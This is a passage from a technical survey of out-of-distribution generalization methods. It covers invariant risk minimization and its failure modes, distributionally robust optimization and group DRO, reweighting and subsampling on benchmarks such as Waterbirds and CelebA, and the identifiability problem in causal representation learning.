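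This predictor isn't invariant in the original sense. When both bits are +1, it outputs 0.96, while the true average of Y is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When only X1 is +1, it outputs 0.29, but the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. Scaling all the outputs up would improve the second prediction and worsen the first, and in each environment the two effects cancel exactly. Exact IRM lets the classifier adjust each output separately, so it detects both errors.

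Increasing λ therefore makes the solution worse here. The solution moves smoothly from ERM at λ = 0 to linear IRM, and it relies more on the color as λ grows.

This failure worsens the loss but not the accuracy. All three trained predictors give X1 the larger weight, so their predictions always agree and are correct 90% of the time in every environment. The problem also doesn't arise in the original Colored MNIST, the standard demonstration of IRMv1. With the squared loss and predictors of this form, the extra solutions exist only if α is below about 0.146, and in Colored MNIST α is 0.25.

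When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the new error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed the digit and the color separately, a setup closer to the two-bit model.

Exact IRM can also select a poor predictor. In another example from the same paper, two features each have a perfectly stable relation to the label, but one of them is sometimes zero and then carries no information about the label. The frequency of zeros depends on the environment. If zeros are rare in training, IRM selects that feature, whose loss can rise from just under 0.47 to 0.50 in new environments, while the other feature's loss stays at 0.47. Both predictors are invariant because invariance requires a stable relation to the label, not a stable loss.

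### Finite data and the choice of penalty weight

With finite data, even a truly invariant predictor looks slightly different in each environment. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments in which α is 0.25 and β is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Linear IRM finds the invariant predictor in this case. To imitate sampling error, they then change α to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and make equally small changes to β. The best weight on X1 alone becomes 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments. No nonzero weight satisfies all three constraints, so linear IRM returns the predictor that always outputs zero.

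IRMv1 tolerates small differences if λ is moderate, but not if λ is very large. A small λ, however, lets the model use spurious features. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ should grow with the amount of data at a suitable rate. They also describe work by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, who let the constraints hold only approximately and bounded the number of examples needed to come close to the result with unlimited data. These researchers argue that IRM can beat ERM only if the environments overlap substantially.

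IRMv1 can learn the zero predictor in practice. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trained networks with IRMv1 on the original Colored MNIST and on a new dataset where the spurious feature is an image's texture. With the usual squared penalty, the training and test losses were both 0.69, the loss of a classifier that always gives both labels a probability of 50%. Average test accuracy on Colored MNIST was 23%, compared with 66.9% in the original IRM paper.

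Part of the problem is optimization. Huh and Baidya studied a regression problem with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. The predictors with zero penalty form an ellipse in each environment, and the two ellipses cross at four points: the invariant predictor, the zero predictor and two that use the spurious feature. Gradient descent approached different points depending on where it started, and most runs missed the invariant predictor. The augmented Lagrangian, a different optimization method, keeps a running total of past constraint violations, which lets it satisfy the constraints without an enormous penalty weight. It raised IRMv1's test accuracy on Colored MNIST to 66%.

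How should λ be set, then? Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, offer a partial theory, borrowed from the physics of phase transitions. They write the weight on a feature as the product of two parameters, w and θ, as in a small two-layer network. What happens as the penalty grows depends on its form when these parameters are small:

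- A penalty proportional to w² removes the feature completely at a finite strength, (a²/μ − μ)/γ.
- A penalty proportional to w²θ² shrinks the feature's weight but never brings it to zero.

The value a measures how well the feature predicts the label, μ is the ordinary weight decay, and γ measures how much the feature's behavior varies between environments. If a = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, a shortcut with γ = 1 disappears at a penalty strength of 2.4, while an equally predictive feature with γ = 0.1 remains until the strength reaches 24. Any strength between the two removes only the shortcut. With a penalty of the other kind, no strength does this, and the designer has to trade one feature against the other. Wang and colleagues place Fishr, the method that matches gradient variances, in this group.

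The calculation takes γ as known. Wang and colleagues note that a finite number of training environments can't determine these sensitivities uniquely without further assumptions, so the problem of too few environments returns.

### Repairs and their conditions

IRM requires the average label, given the prediction, to be the same in every environment. Huh and Baidya propose a method, MRI, that reverses this condition by requiring the average prediction, given the label, to be the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, compares only the average product of prediction and label across environments.

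In the two-bit example this product is 0.8a + bc. It can be equal in two environments only if b = 0, so MRI-v1 discards the color and finds the same predictor as exact IRM. Unlike IRMv1's constraint, this one is linear in the weights, and it has no extra crossing points where training can get stuck. The same argument works for any linear predictor. The invariant features contribute the same amount to the average product in every environment, so the spurious features must too. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and the environments are in general position, the spurious features' weights must be zero. The threshold is the same as Rosenfeld and colleagues', but the proof requires neither two-valued labels nor Gaussian features.

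In return, MRI requires the distributions of the label and of the invariant features to be the same in every environment. The earlier regression example violates this requirement, because X1 causes Y and both vary more in one environment than in the other. Equal average products would then require the weight on X1 to be minus twice the weight on X2. The best predictor of that form always outputs zero, so MRI would discard the true cause.

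On the images with spurious textures, where its conditions held, MRI-v1 reached a test accuracy of 86%, compared with 50% for ERM and 77% for the better version of IRMv1. A variant of IRM with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the representation can retain about the input, did significantly worse than MRI-v1 on the same dataset. On two benchmarks of natural images, however, Huh and Baidya found that MRI-v1 did not significantly improve on ERM. They suggest this is because the environments overlap too little.

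Lai and Wang (2024) observe in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* that IRMv1's squared gradients resemble a measure of how much a function varies, which engineers use to remove noise from images. Averaging the absolute sizes of an image's gradients preserves sharp edges better than averaging their squares. Lai and Wang likewise replace the squares in IRM with absolute sizes, which should keep the error flat across most changes of environment.

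The guarantee requires the training environments, possibly extended by combining them, to include every environment the model will encounter. The penalty weight must also vary with the representation, so that the penalty makes up the difference between the average error and the worst error over all environments. Computing that weight requires already knowing the worst error.

In simulations where training had environment labels, the new version's lowest accuracy across four test environments was 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than IRM's. In predicting the prices of newer houses from those of older ones, it nearly halved IRM's squared error, from 0.82 to 0.44, but ERM's error was also 0.44. A variant that infers the environments from the year of construction had an error of 0.34.

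Other work asks when the original IRM problem is the right one to solve. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that its exact solution minimizes the OOD risk in a broad setting. They split the input into X1 and X2 and allow every distribution in which the relation between X1 and Y stays the same. For regression with squared error, the proof requires that:

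- any continuous representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments
- the training environments together cover all possible values of X1
- the representation has at least as many dimensions as X1
- the probability density of Y given X1 is continuous

The theorem doesn't require linear relations, Gaussian noise or a particular causal graph. But the first condition assumes much of what IRM was supposed to achieve, and Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody yet knows what would ensure it in this setting. For classification, they replace the last condition with the requirement that at least two labels remain possible for every value of X1. A clear picture of a cow violates this requirement because the animal's shape determines the label. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so IRM may still work in such cases, though without the theorem's guarantee.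 The theorem also doesn't cover IRMv1 or predictors that are only nearly invariant, such as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed.

### How many environments are enough?

How many training environments IRM needs depends on what counts as success and on how new environments relate to old ones. Kamath and colleagues show that almost any two environments reveal all the invariances exact IRM needs if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and a few parameters control the environment through analytic functions. These functions are so smooth that their values in a small region determine them everywhere. The two-bit example meets these conditions. If the functions are merely continuous, a relation that holds across infinitely many training environments may still change just outside the range they cover. For continuous inputs, or for linear IRM, the proof requires a whole region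 of training environments, not just two.

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes that training and test environments are drawn at random from the same source, and that some candidate classifier has a tolerable error in all of them. It makes no assumption about what stays invariant. The goal is an error below a threshold τ in almost every new environment. The method chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across the training environments.

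The number of environments it needs depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of environments that the candidate classifiers can split in every possible way. For each way of dividing the set in two, some candidate must have an error above τ throughout one part and below τ by a margin α throughout the other. With n training environments, the share of new environments where the chosen classifier exceeds τ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

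(d·log²n + log(1/δ)) / n

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, for a slightly larger family of environments and a somewhat stricter threshold. If d is 10 and the designer accepts failure in 5% of new environments, the ratio d/0.05 gives a rough figure of 200 training environments, before constants and logarithms. If all the environments are similar enough to one another, d is 1. Because d is never much larger than the VC-dimension of the candidate classifiers, any set of classifiers that can be learned from enough examples can also be learned in this sense from enough environments.

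Dwork and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than IRM's. It covers an environment in which the correlations reverse only if such environments also turn up in the random draws, and even then the classifier may fail in a small share of them. Ordinary ERM doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 30% in every environment, and another has an error rate of 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error rate is lower, at 25%.

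### When ordinary training is enough

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes ERM in a model with two binary features, one invariant and one a spurious shortcut, whose errors are independent. The learner, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, follows the shortcut when it is more accurate than the invariant feature on average in training, and otherwise follows the invariant feature.

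This fits the two versions of Colored MNIST. In the original, color predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so ERM relies on color. In Kamath and colleagues' version, color is correct 77.5% of the time and shape 90%, so ERM already predicts the same labels as an invariant predictor.

Following the shortcut is not always harmful. Li considers a case where the invariant feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training. If the shortcut is right only 35% of the time in a new environment, a classifier that follows it has an error of 65%. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the error is 15%, which is lower than the invariant feature's 22.5%. We can't tell from training data alone which of these will happen.

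Li also proves that if the invariant feature is always right, the classifier makes no errors in any environment, although it still gives the shortcut some weight. Image classifiers can still fail on cows at the beach because they have to extract the animal's shape from pixels, whereas Li's model receives the two features directly.

Zhu and colleagues give a more general condition. If a single classifier is optimal in every environment, then pooled ERM, with enough data and a flexible enough model, can achieve an average error as low as any method that uses information about the environment. They think this condition holds in most image benchmarks, but it doesn't hold in Colored MNIST, where the best guess for a given digit and color depends on how reliable the color is in that environment.

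If the best classifier varies between environments, pooling them raises the error by at least γε/2. Here γ is the smallest margin by which the best prediction is more probable than the runner-up, across all inputs and environment descriptions, and ε is the probability that two random descriptions lead to different best predictions for the same input. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the error rises by at least 10 percentage points.

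IRM doesn't recover this loss, because it also predicts without using the environment. On a dataset of sentences whose sentiment annotators disagreed about, Zhu and colleagues measured 48.1% accuracy for IRM and 49.1% for pooled ERM. Ordinary training reached 90.5% when the model was also given a description of the annotator, such as their age and the region where they grew up.

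## Distributionally robust optimization and worst-group training

Invariant risk minimization tries to infer from a few environments which relations will hold in all the others. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) leaves that judgement to the designer, who chooses the set 𝒬 of distributions over which training minimizes the worst expected loss:

minimize over θ: max E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)], over all distributions Q in 𝒬

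Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on one example. Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimization to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how many newspapers a vendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

### Choosing the set of distributions

A divergence ball contains every distribution within a given distance of the training distribution P. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) defines the distance from P to Q as the average of f(Q/P) under P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. With a finite dataset, each distribution in the ball is a set of weights on the training examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) points out that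 the ball leaves out any distribution that includes cases to which P gives no probability. If 2% of the cow photographs show beaches, a large enough ball includes a distribution in which half of them do, but if none show beaches, no ball of any radius includes such a distribution.

A Wasserstein ball is defined by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so it also covers altered versions of the training examples. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use such a ball to train networks on worst-case perturbations of their inputs, and can certify a moderate level of robustness. This protects against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to mislead a model. But replacing the pasture behind a cow with a beach changes most of the pixels in a photograph, and a ball wide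 enough to allow that would also allow changes that turn the cow into something else. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* tries to avoid such implausible cases by using a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to build a set of difficult but realistic distributions.

The designer can also divide the training data into labelled groups and let 𝒬 contain all mixtures of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst group. Minimizing the worst-case loss over 𝒬 therefore means minimizing the loss of the worst group, a method called group DRO. It protects against any change in the groups' proportions, even one that leaves only a single group, but not against changes within a group.

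The Waterbirds dataset shows the difficulty of using a very wide divergence ball to avoid the work of labelling groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

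A chi-squared ball must have a radius of at least 4,795/56 − 1, or about 85, to contain the distribution made up of only those 56 images. A ball that large also contains the corresponding distribution for every other set of 56 images, of which there are more than 10^130. One of these sets contains the 56 images with the highest loss, which may be blurred, mislabelled or unusual. DRO would then train mainly for a test distribution made up of the model's hardest cases, which is unlikely to occur.

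### Why divergence balls add little in classification

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that DRO with a divergence ball can return the same classifier as ERM. The simplest case uses the error rate as the loss, so that each example counts as either 0 or 1. The worst distribution moves as much weight as the radius allows from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. How much it can move depends only on the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong. For a chi-squared ball of radius δ, a classifier with an error rate of R has a worst-case error rate of

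R + √(δR(1 − R))

as long as this is below 1. With δ = 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 10% gives a worst-case rate of 31%, and 20% gives 48%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error always has the lower worst-case error too, so DRO ranks classifiers exactly as ERM does. It makes no difference whether the errors are scattered or all concern cows on beaches.

Neural networks are usually trained on the cross-entropy instead of the error rate, but Hu and colleagues obtain similar results for the cross-entropy. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, some DRO solution predicts the same labels as the best possible classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and two classes, any DRO solution is also a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of ERM with a steeper loss function, which makes training more sensitive to outliers. Regression models are usually trained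 and tested on the same loss, so DRO can make them more robust, although outliers are still a problem.

Hu and colleagues attribute these results partly to the ball's flexibility, since it lets each example's weight vary separately. They instead give all the examples in a group the same weight, with groups based on the class, a subcategory, or the time and place of collection. They compared the methods on the *adult* dataset, measuring the worst error rate over a range of changes in the class proportions. ERM and DRO with a divergence ball both had a worst-case error of 30.4%, while the grouped version had 19.1%. The grouped version's error on the original distribution was higher, 18.7% compared with 15.3% for ERM.

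### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues train neural networks on the worst-group objective by alternating two updates. The first raises the weights of groups with high loss. In the form given by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, it is

q_g ← q_g · exp(ν · R_g), followed by rescaling so that the weights add up to 1

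where q_g is the weight of group g, R_g is its current average loss, and ν sets how quickly the weights change. The second update is a gradient step on the model's parameters, in which each group's loss counts in proportion to its weight.

Suppose groups A and B each start with a weight of 0.5, and ν is 0.5. The model's loss is 0.2 on group A and 1.2 on group B.

1. The weights become 0.5 · exp(0.1) = 0.553 and 0.5 · exp(0.6) = 0.911. After rescaling they are 0.38 and 0.62. The gradient step then minimizes 0.38 times A's loss plus 0.62 times B's loss. Say that this raises A's loss to 0.3 and reduces B's to 0.8.
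2. The weights are multiplied by exp(0.15) and exp(0.4). After rescaling they are 0.32 and 0.68, so the next gradient step favors group B even more.

The weights stop changing when the two groups' losses are equal. Under ERM, each group's weight stays fixed at its share of the data. If B made up 5% of the examples, its average loss would have a weight of 5%, however high it was.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. They also found that an earlier algorithm, which selected the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their algorithm avoids this by updating gradually, and it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

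### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is the spurious feature, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Both datasets have four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, and limited overfitting in two ways. One was to multiply the usual penalty on large weights by 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, and the other was to stop after one pass through the data.

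| Dataset and training | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
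| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA but helped on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the unregularized method as no better than ERM. With strong regularization, group DRO did far better than ERM on the worst group in both datasets and lost at most 3 points of average accuracy.

Regularization alone made ERM worse for the smallest groups. A strongly regularized network can't fit every example, so ERM lowers the average loss by fitting the large groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on its worst group was 36% even in the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

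Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a hyperparameter. With C = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group with 56 images and 0.03 to that of the largest group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by about one point.

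Worst-group training can help even when the groups aren't exactly right. In one experiment on CelebA, the researchers used lipstick instead of gender to define the groups and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, 8 points lower than with the correct groups but about twice ERM's 37.8%.

### Why weights stop mattering when a network fits everything

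A large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero. The worst group's training loss is then close to zero too, so the solution is nearly optimal for ERM, group DRO and any other weighting of the same examples. The groups may still differ greatly in test error, but we can no longer see this from their training losses.

Zhai and colleagues show that in linear regression, the weights on the training examples don't affect which solution training finds, even though many solutions fit the data perfectly. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the model's parameters. The weights change the multiples, but the total change is always a combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the data.

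For example, take two training examples with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let the target be 1 for both. The parameters (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both fit the examples perfectly, although the first set doesn't use the third input and the second uses only that input. Gradient descent from zero instead ends at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), whether the two examples have equal weight or one has a hundred times the weight of the other.

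Zhai and colleagues confirmed this by training a linear model on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Their proof covers any method that reweights examples during training, if the weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small enough. For regression, the proof extends to very wide neural networks. For linear classification, all these methods converge to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

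Regularization changes the result only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. In regression, if a regularized wide network's training error still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by on the order of √ε. This agrees with the CelebA results, where group DRO helped only when the network could no longer fit all the training data.

However, the theory assumes very long training and either linear models or extremely wide networks. Practical networks seem not to follow it exactly, given the 17-point gain on Waterbirds with standard regularization. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing more than the example weights, by using more data, a better starting point for training, or a loss function that requires larger margins for small groups.

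### Simple balancing

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether balancing the groups works as well as group DRO, since group DRO might help mainly by increasing the influence of small groups. When they sampled every group equally often, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO after a similar hyperparameter search.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 50 combinations of hyperparameters for each method and five runs of each combination. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text datasets: MultiNLI, which Sagawa and colleagues had also tested, and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are the spurious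 feature. In CivilComments the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. "Subsampling" here means discarding examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. Worst-group test accuracies were as follows:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
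| Sampling groups equally | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The three methods that use group labels did not differ significantly except on MultiNLI. Subsampling performed comparably to the other two on Waterbirds with only 224 of the 4,795 images, and it trained about seven times as fast as group DRO. It also depended least on regularization. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, its worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average, compared with 10.3 for group DRO. Removing examples, unlike reweighting them, can move the maximum-margin boundary.

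*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce a maximum-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group then tends to contain more extreme examples, and the classifier's boundary depends on those examples. Making the groups equal in size removes this imbalance.

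Group DRO's advantage on MultiNLI was more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the spurious feature is mild. Only about 7% of the training examples contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn other features too. Balancing removes the correlation completely but discards most of the data, while group DRO can adjust the weights according to the losses.

ERM also did much better than in the earlier experiments, reaching 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reported 63.7% for their best ERM model. Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings, including the batch size, which was 4 in their best ERM run and 128 in the original experiments. Much of group DRO's apparent advantage on Waterbirds disappeared when ERM was tuned more thoroughly. For every method, including ERM, Idrissi and colleagues used group labels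 in the validation set to choose hyperparameters and the stopping point.

### Guessing the groups

Labelling the spurious feature in every training example is expensive, so several methods try to do without these labels. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) first trains an ERM model for a limited time and lists the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a new model on the same data, with each listed example repeated many times. JTT relies on the first model learning the spurious feature early, so that its mistakes are mostly examples where that feature predicts the wrong label.

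On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19% of the list but only 1.2% of the training data. When Liu and colleagues swapped each listed example for another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The method's performance apparently depends on which groups the listed examples come from rather than on the individual examples.

JTT did better than CVaR DRO, which defines 𝒬 without group labels by minimizing the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. If α is close to the smallest group's share of the data, this objective is an upper bound on the worst-group loss. But the examples with the highest loss changed throughout training and often came from other groups. On the Waterbirds dataset, the smallest group, waterbirds on land, made up between 1% and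 10% of them. Updating JTT's list every ten epochs, which makes it more like CVaR DRO, reduced its accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%.

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two models at once and gives more weight to examples that the first, deliberately biased model finds hard. None of these three methods uses group labels in training, but they all need them for tuning. The table gives worst-group test accuracy when Liu and colleagues chose hyperparameters by worst-group or by average accuracy on the validation set:

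| Dataset and tuning | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, tuned on average | 62.0% | 44.1% | 62.5% |
| CelebA, tuned on worst group | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, tuned on average | 36.1% | 24.4% | 40.6% |

In the same experiments, ERM tuned on worst-group accuracy reached 72.6% and 47.2%, more than any of the three methods achieved without group labels. Tuning on average accuracy tended to select weaker regularization and longer training, and reweighting has little effect under those conditions.

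The labelled set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. Someone still has to know what the spurious feature is to label it. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses a small labelled set more directly, by training a model to predict the groups and then running group DRO on its predictions. One can also retrain only the network's last layer on group-labelled data.

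JTT's advantage also shrank in the larger search by Idrissi and colleagues. Its average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets was 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for ERM with classes sampled equally often. When tuned without group labels, JTT lost almost 20 points and ERM almost 16.

### Robust training over environments

Group DRO can also use environments, such as hospitals, as its groups. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a general version of this, which minimizes the maximum of R^e(f) − r_e over the training environments. The baselines r_e allow for some environments being harder than others. They prove that, under mild conditions, any solution is a stationary point of

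Σ λ_e R^e(f)

for some nonnegative weights λ_e. This is ERM on a reweighted mixture of the training environments. The reason is that at the solution, no small step can reduce the loss in all of the worst environments at once. Their gradients must therefore cancel for some choice of weights.

In the earlier regression example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. ERM on any mixture of the two training environments gives X2 a weight between 0.909 and 0.952. DRO stays within this range for any choice of baselines, so it cannot recover the causal rule, which gives X2 no weight. With all baselines at zero, the noisier environment is always the worst, so DRO minimizes the error in that environment alone and gives X2 a weight of 0.952, slightly more than ERM's 0.938.

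Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, extend the result to infinite sets of distributions, including for the non-convex losses of neural networks. They also prove the converse that any local minimum of ERM on a mixture of the distributions is a local minimum of DRO with suitable baselines. For non-convex losses, a DRO solution may be a stationary point of the reweighted loss without minimizing it. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every weighting leads to a loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou expect such cases to be rare in large networks and conclude that, in practice, an efficient DRO algorithm does not differ substantially from ERM on a well-chosen mixture.

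The baselines matter when one group is hard for reasons that training can't fix, such as poor cameras. Plain DRO would then greatly reduce accuracy on the other groups for a small gain on that one. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model for each group and using its loss as the group's baseline. If these separate models aren't good enough, DRO can't help, because no single model of the same type can do better on a group than a model trained for that group alone.

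DRO works on Waterbirds, unlike in the regression example, because the four groups include birds on the "wrong" background, so some mixtures of the groups contain no correlation between background and label. In Colored MNIST, color agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the training environments, while shape agrees with it only 75% of the time, so DRO over these environments favors a classifier that uses color. If the groups were combinations of color and label instead, the color rule would be wrong on every example in two of the four groups, and DRO would not select it. Defining the groups this way requires a label for the spurious feature, whereas IRM requires only a label for the environment each example came from.

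Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, combine the two approaches. ECTR gives more weight to difficult examples within each environment, and a penalty keeps these weights from concentrating on a few examples. ECTR also adds the version of IRM's penalty that uses absolute gradients, and computes the prediction loss and this invariance penalty with the same weights. The weighting increases the influence of rare examples that contradict the spurious feature, and comparing environments can reveal that the feature is unstable.

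The tests of ECTR used synthetic data in which an invariant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time. In the hardest setting, a spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 20% and 0.1% of the time in testing, where the features are also noisier. ECTR's worst-group accuracy in this setting was 68.4%, averaged over three runs. It was 60.5% when the weights applied only to the prediction loss, and 64.1% when the weights were not normalized separately within each environment. In the easiest setting, where the spurious feature changed less, full ECTR beat these two variants by about 3 points and 1 point, respectively.

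## Learning and using causal variables

Group DRO needs labels for the spurious feature, and IRM needs environments in which that feature varies. Both requirements would matter less if a model described each photograph by its animal, background and lighting, because the designer could then choose which of these to use for prediction. Causal representation learning tries to extract such a description from raw data. In tables about patients or households, many columns are already variables of this kind, so researchers can test directly whether predicting from causes helps.

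### The programme

Schölkopf and colleagues set out the programme in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. They write the causal variables behind the pixels as S1, …, Sn and assume that a structural equation model connects them. If the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution splits into one factor for each variable:

P(S1, …, Sn) = P(S1 | causes of S1) × … × P(Sn | causes of Sn)

Each factor describes one mechanism. The central hypothesis is that a change in the world usually alters only a few mechanisms. If a herd moves from a pasture to a beach, nearly every background pixel changes, but the mechanism that gives a cow its shape stays the same. A model with a separate part for each mechanism could keep most of its parts after a shift and relearn the others from a few examples.

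This advantage depends on having the right factors. In the weather station example, someone who modelled temperature first and then altitude given temperature would find that both factors changed between Austria and Switzerland, instead of only the distribution of altitude.

### Why observation alone is not enough

Suppose that a camera photographs a lamp whose brightness Z1 and angle Z2 vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define two other variables:

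U1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2 and U2 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2

U1 and U2 are also independent and standard normal, and one can calculate Z1 and Z2 from them. Any process that produces photographs from Z1 and Z2 can therefore be rewritten to produce exactly the same photographs from U1 and U2, so a learner cannot determine which pair is the real one, however many photographs it has.

The difference matters when something changes. Raising the brightness by 2 units changes Z1 but not Z2, while U1 and U2 both change by 1.41. A learner that had learned U1 and U2 would represent this single change as two.

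Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement means separating the independent factors behind the data, so that each learned variable follows one factor. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations preserve their joint distribution but make every new variable depend on every old one. As in the lamp example, converting each factor to a normal variable, rotating, and converting back gives one such transformation. Unlabelled data therefore can't identify the right factors without further assumptions about the model and the data.

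They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using the most prominent methods of the time. Disentanglement depended more on the random seed and hyperparameters than on the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

Causal variables are also hard to learn because they often influence one another. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, so a method that requires independent variables would have to replace at least one of them with a mixture of the two.

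### What restores identifiability

Researchers have found several kinds of extra information that can rule out the wrong variables:

- **Interventions.** If one environment changes only the brightness of the lamp and another only its angle, Z1 and Z2 each move in one environment. U1 and U2 both move in both, so a learner that looks for one change per environment can reject them.
- **Auxiliary labels.** Suppose each photograph is marked "day" or "night", and the variance of the brightness is 1 by day and 4 by night. Z1 and Z2 are independent at both times, but U1 and U2 have a correlation of 0.6 at night.
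- **Paired views.** A photograph and a sensor reading taken at the same moment may depend on overlapping sets of variables. Whatever can be predicted from either one alone must come from the variables they share.
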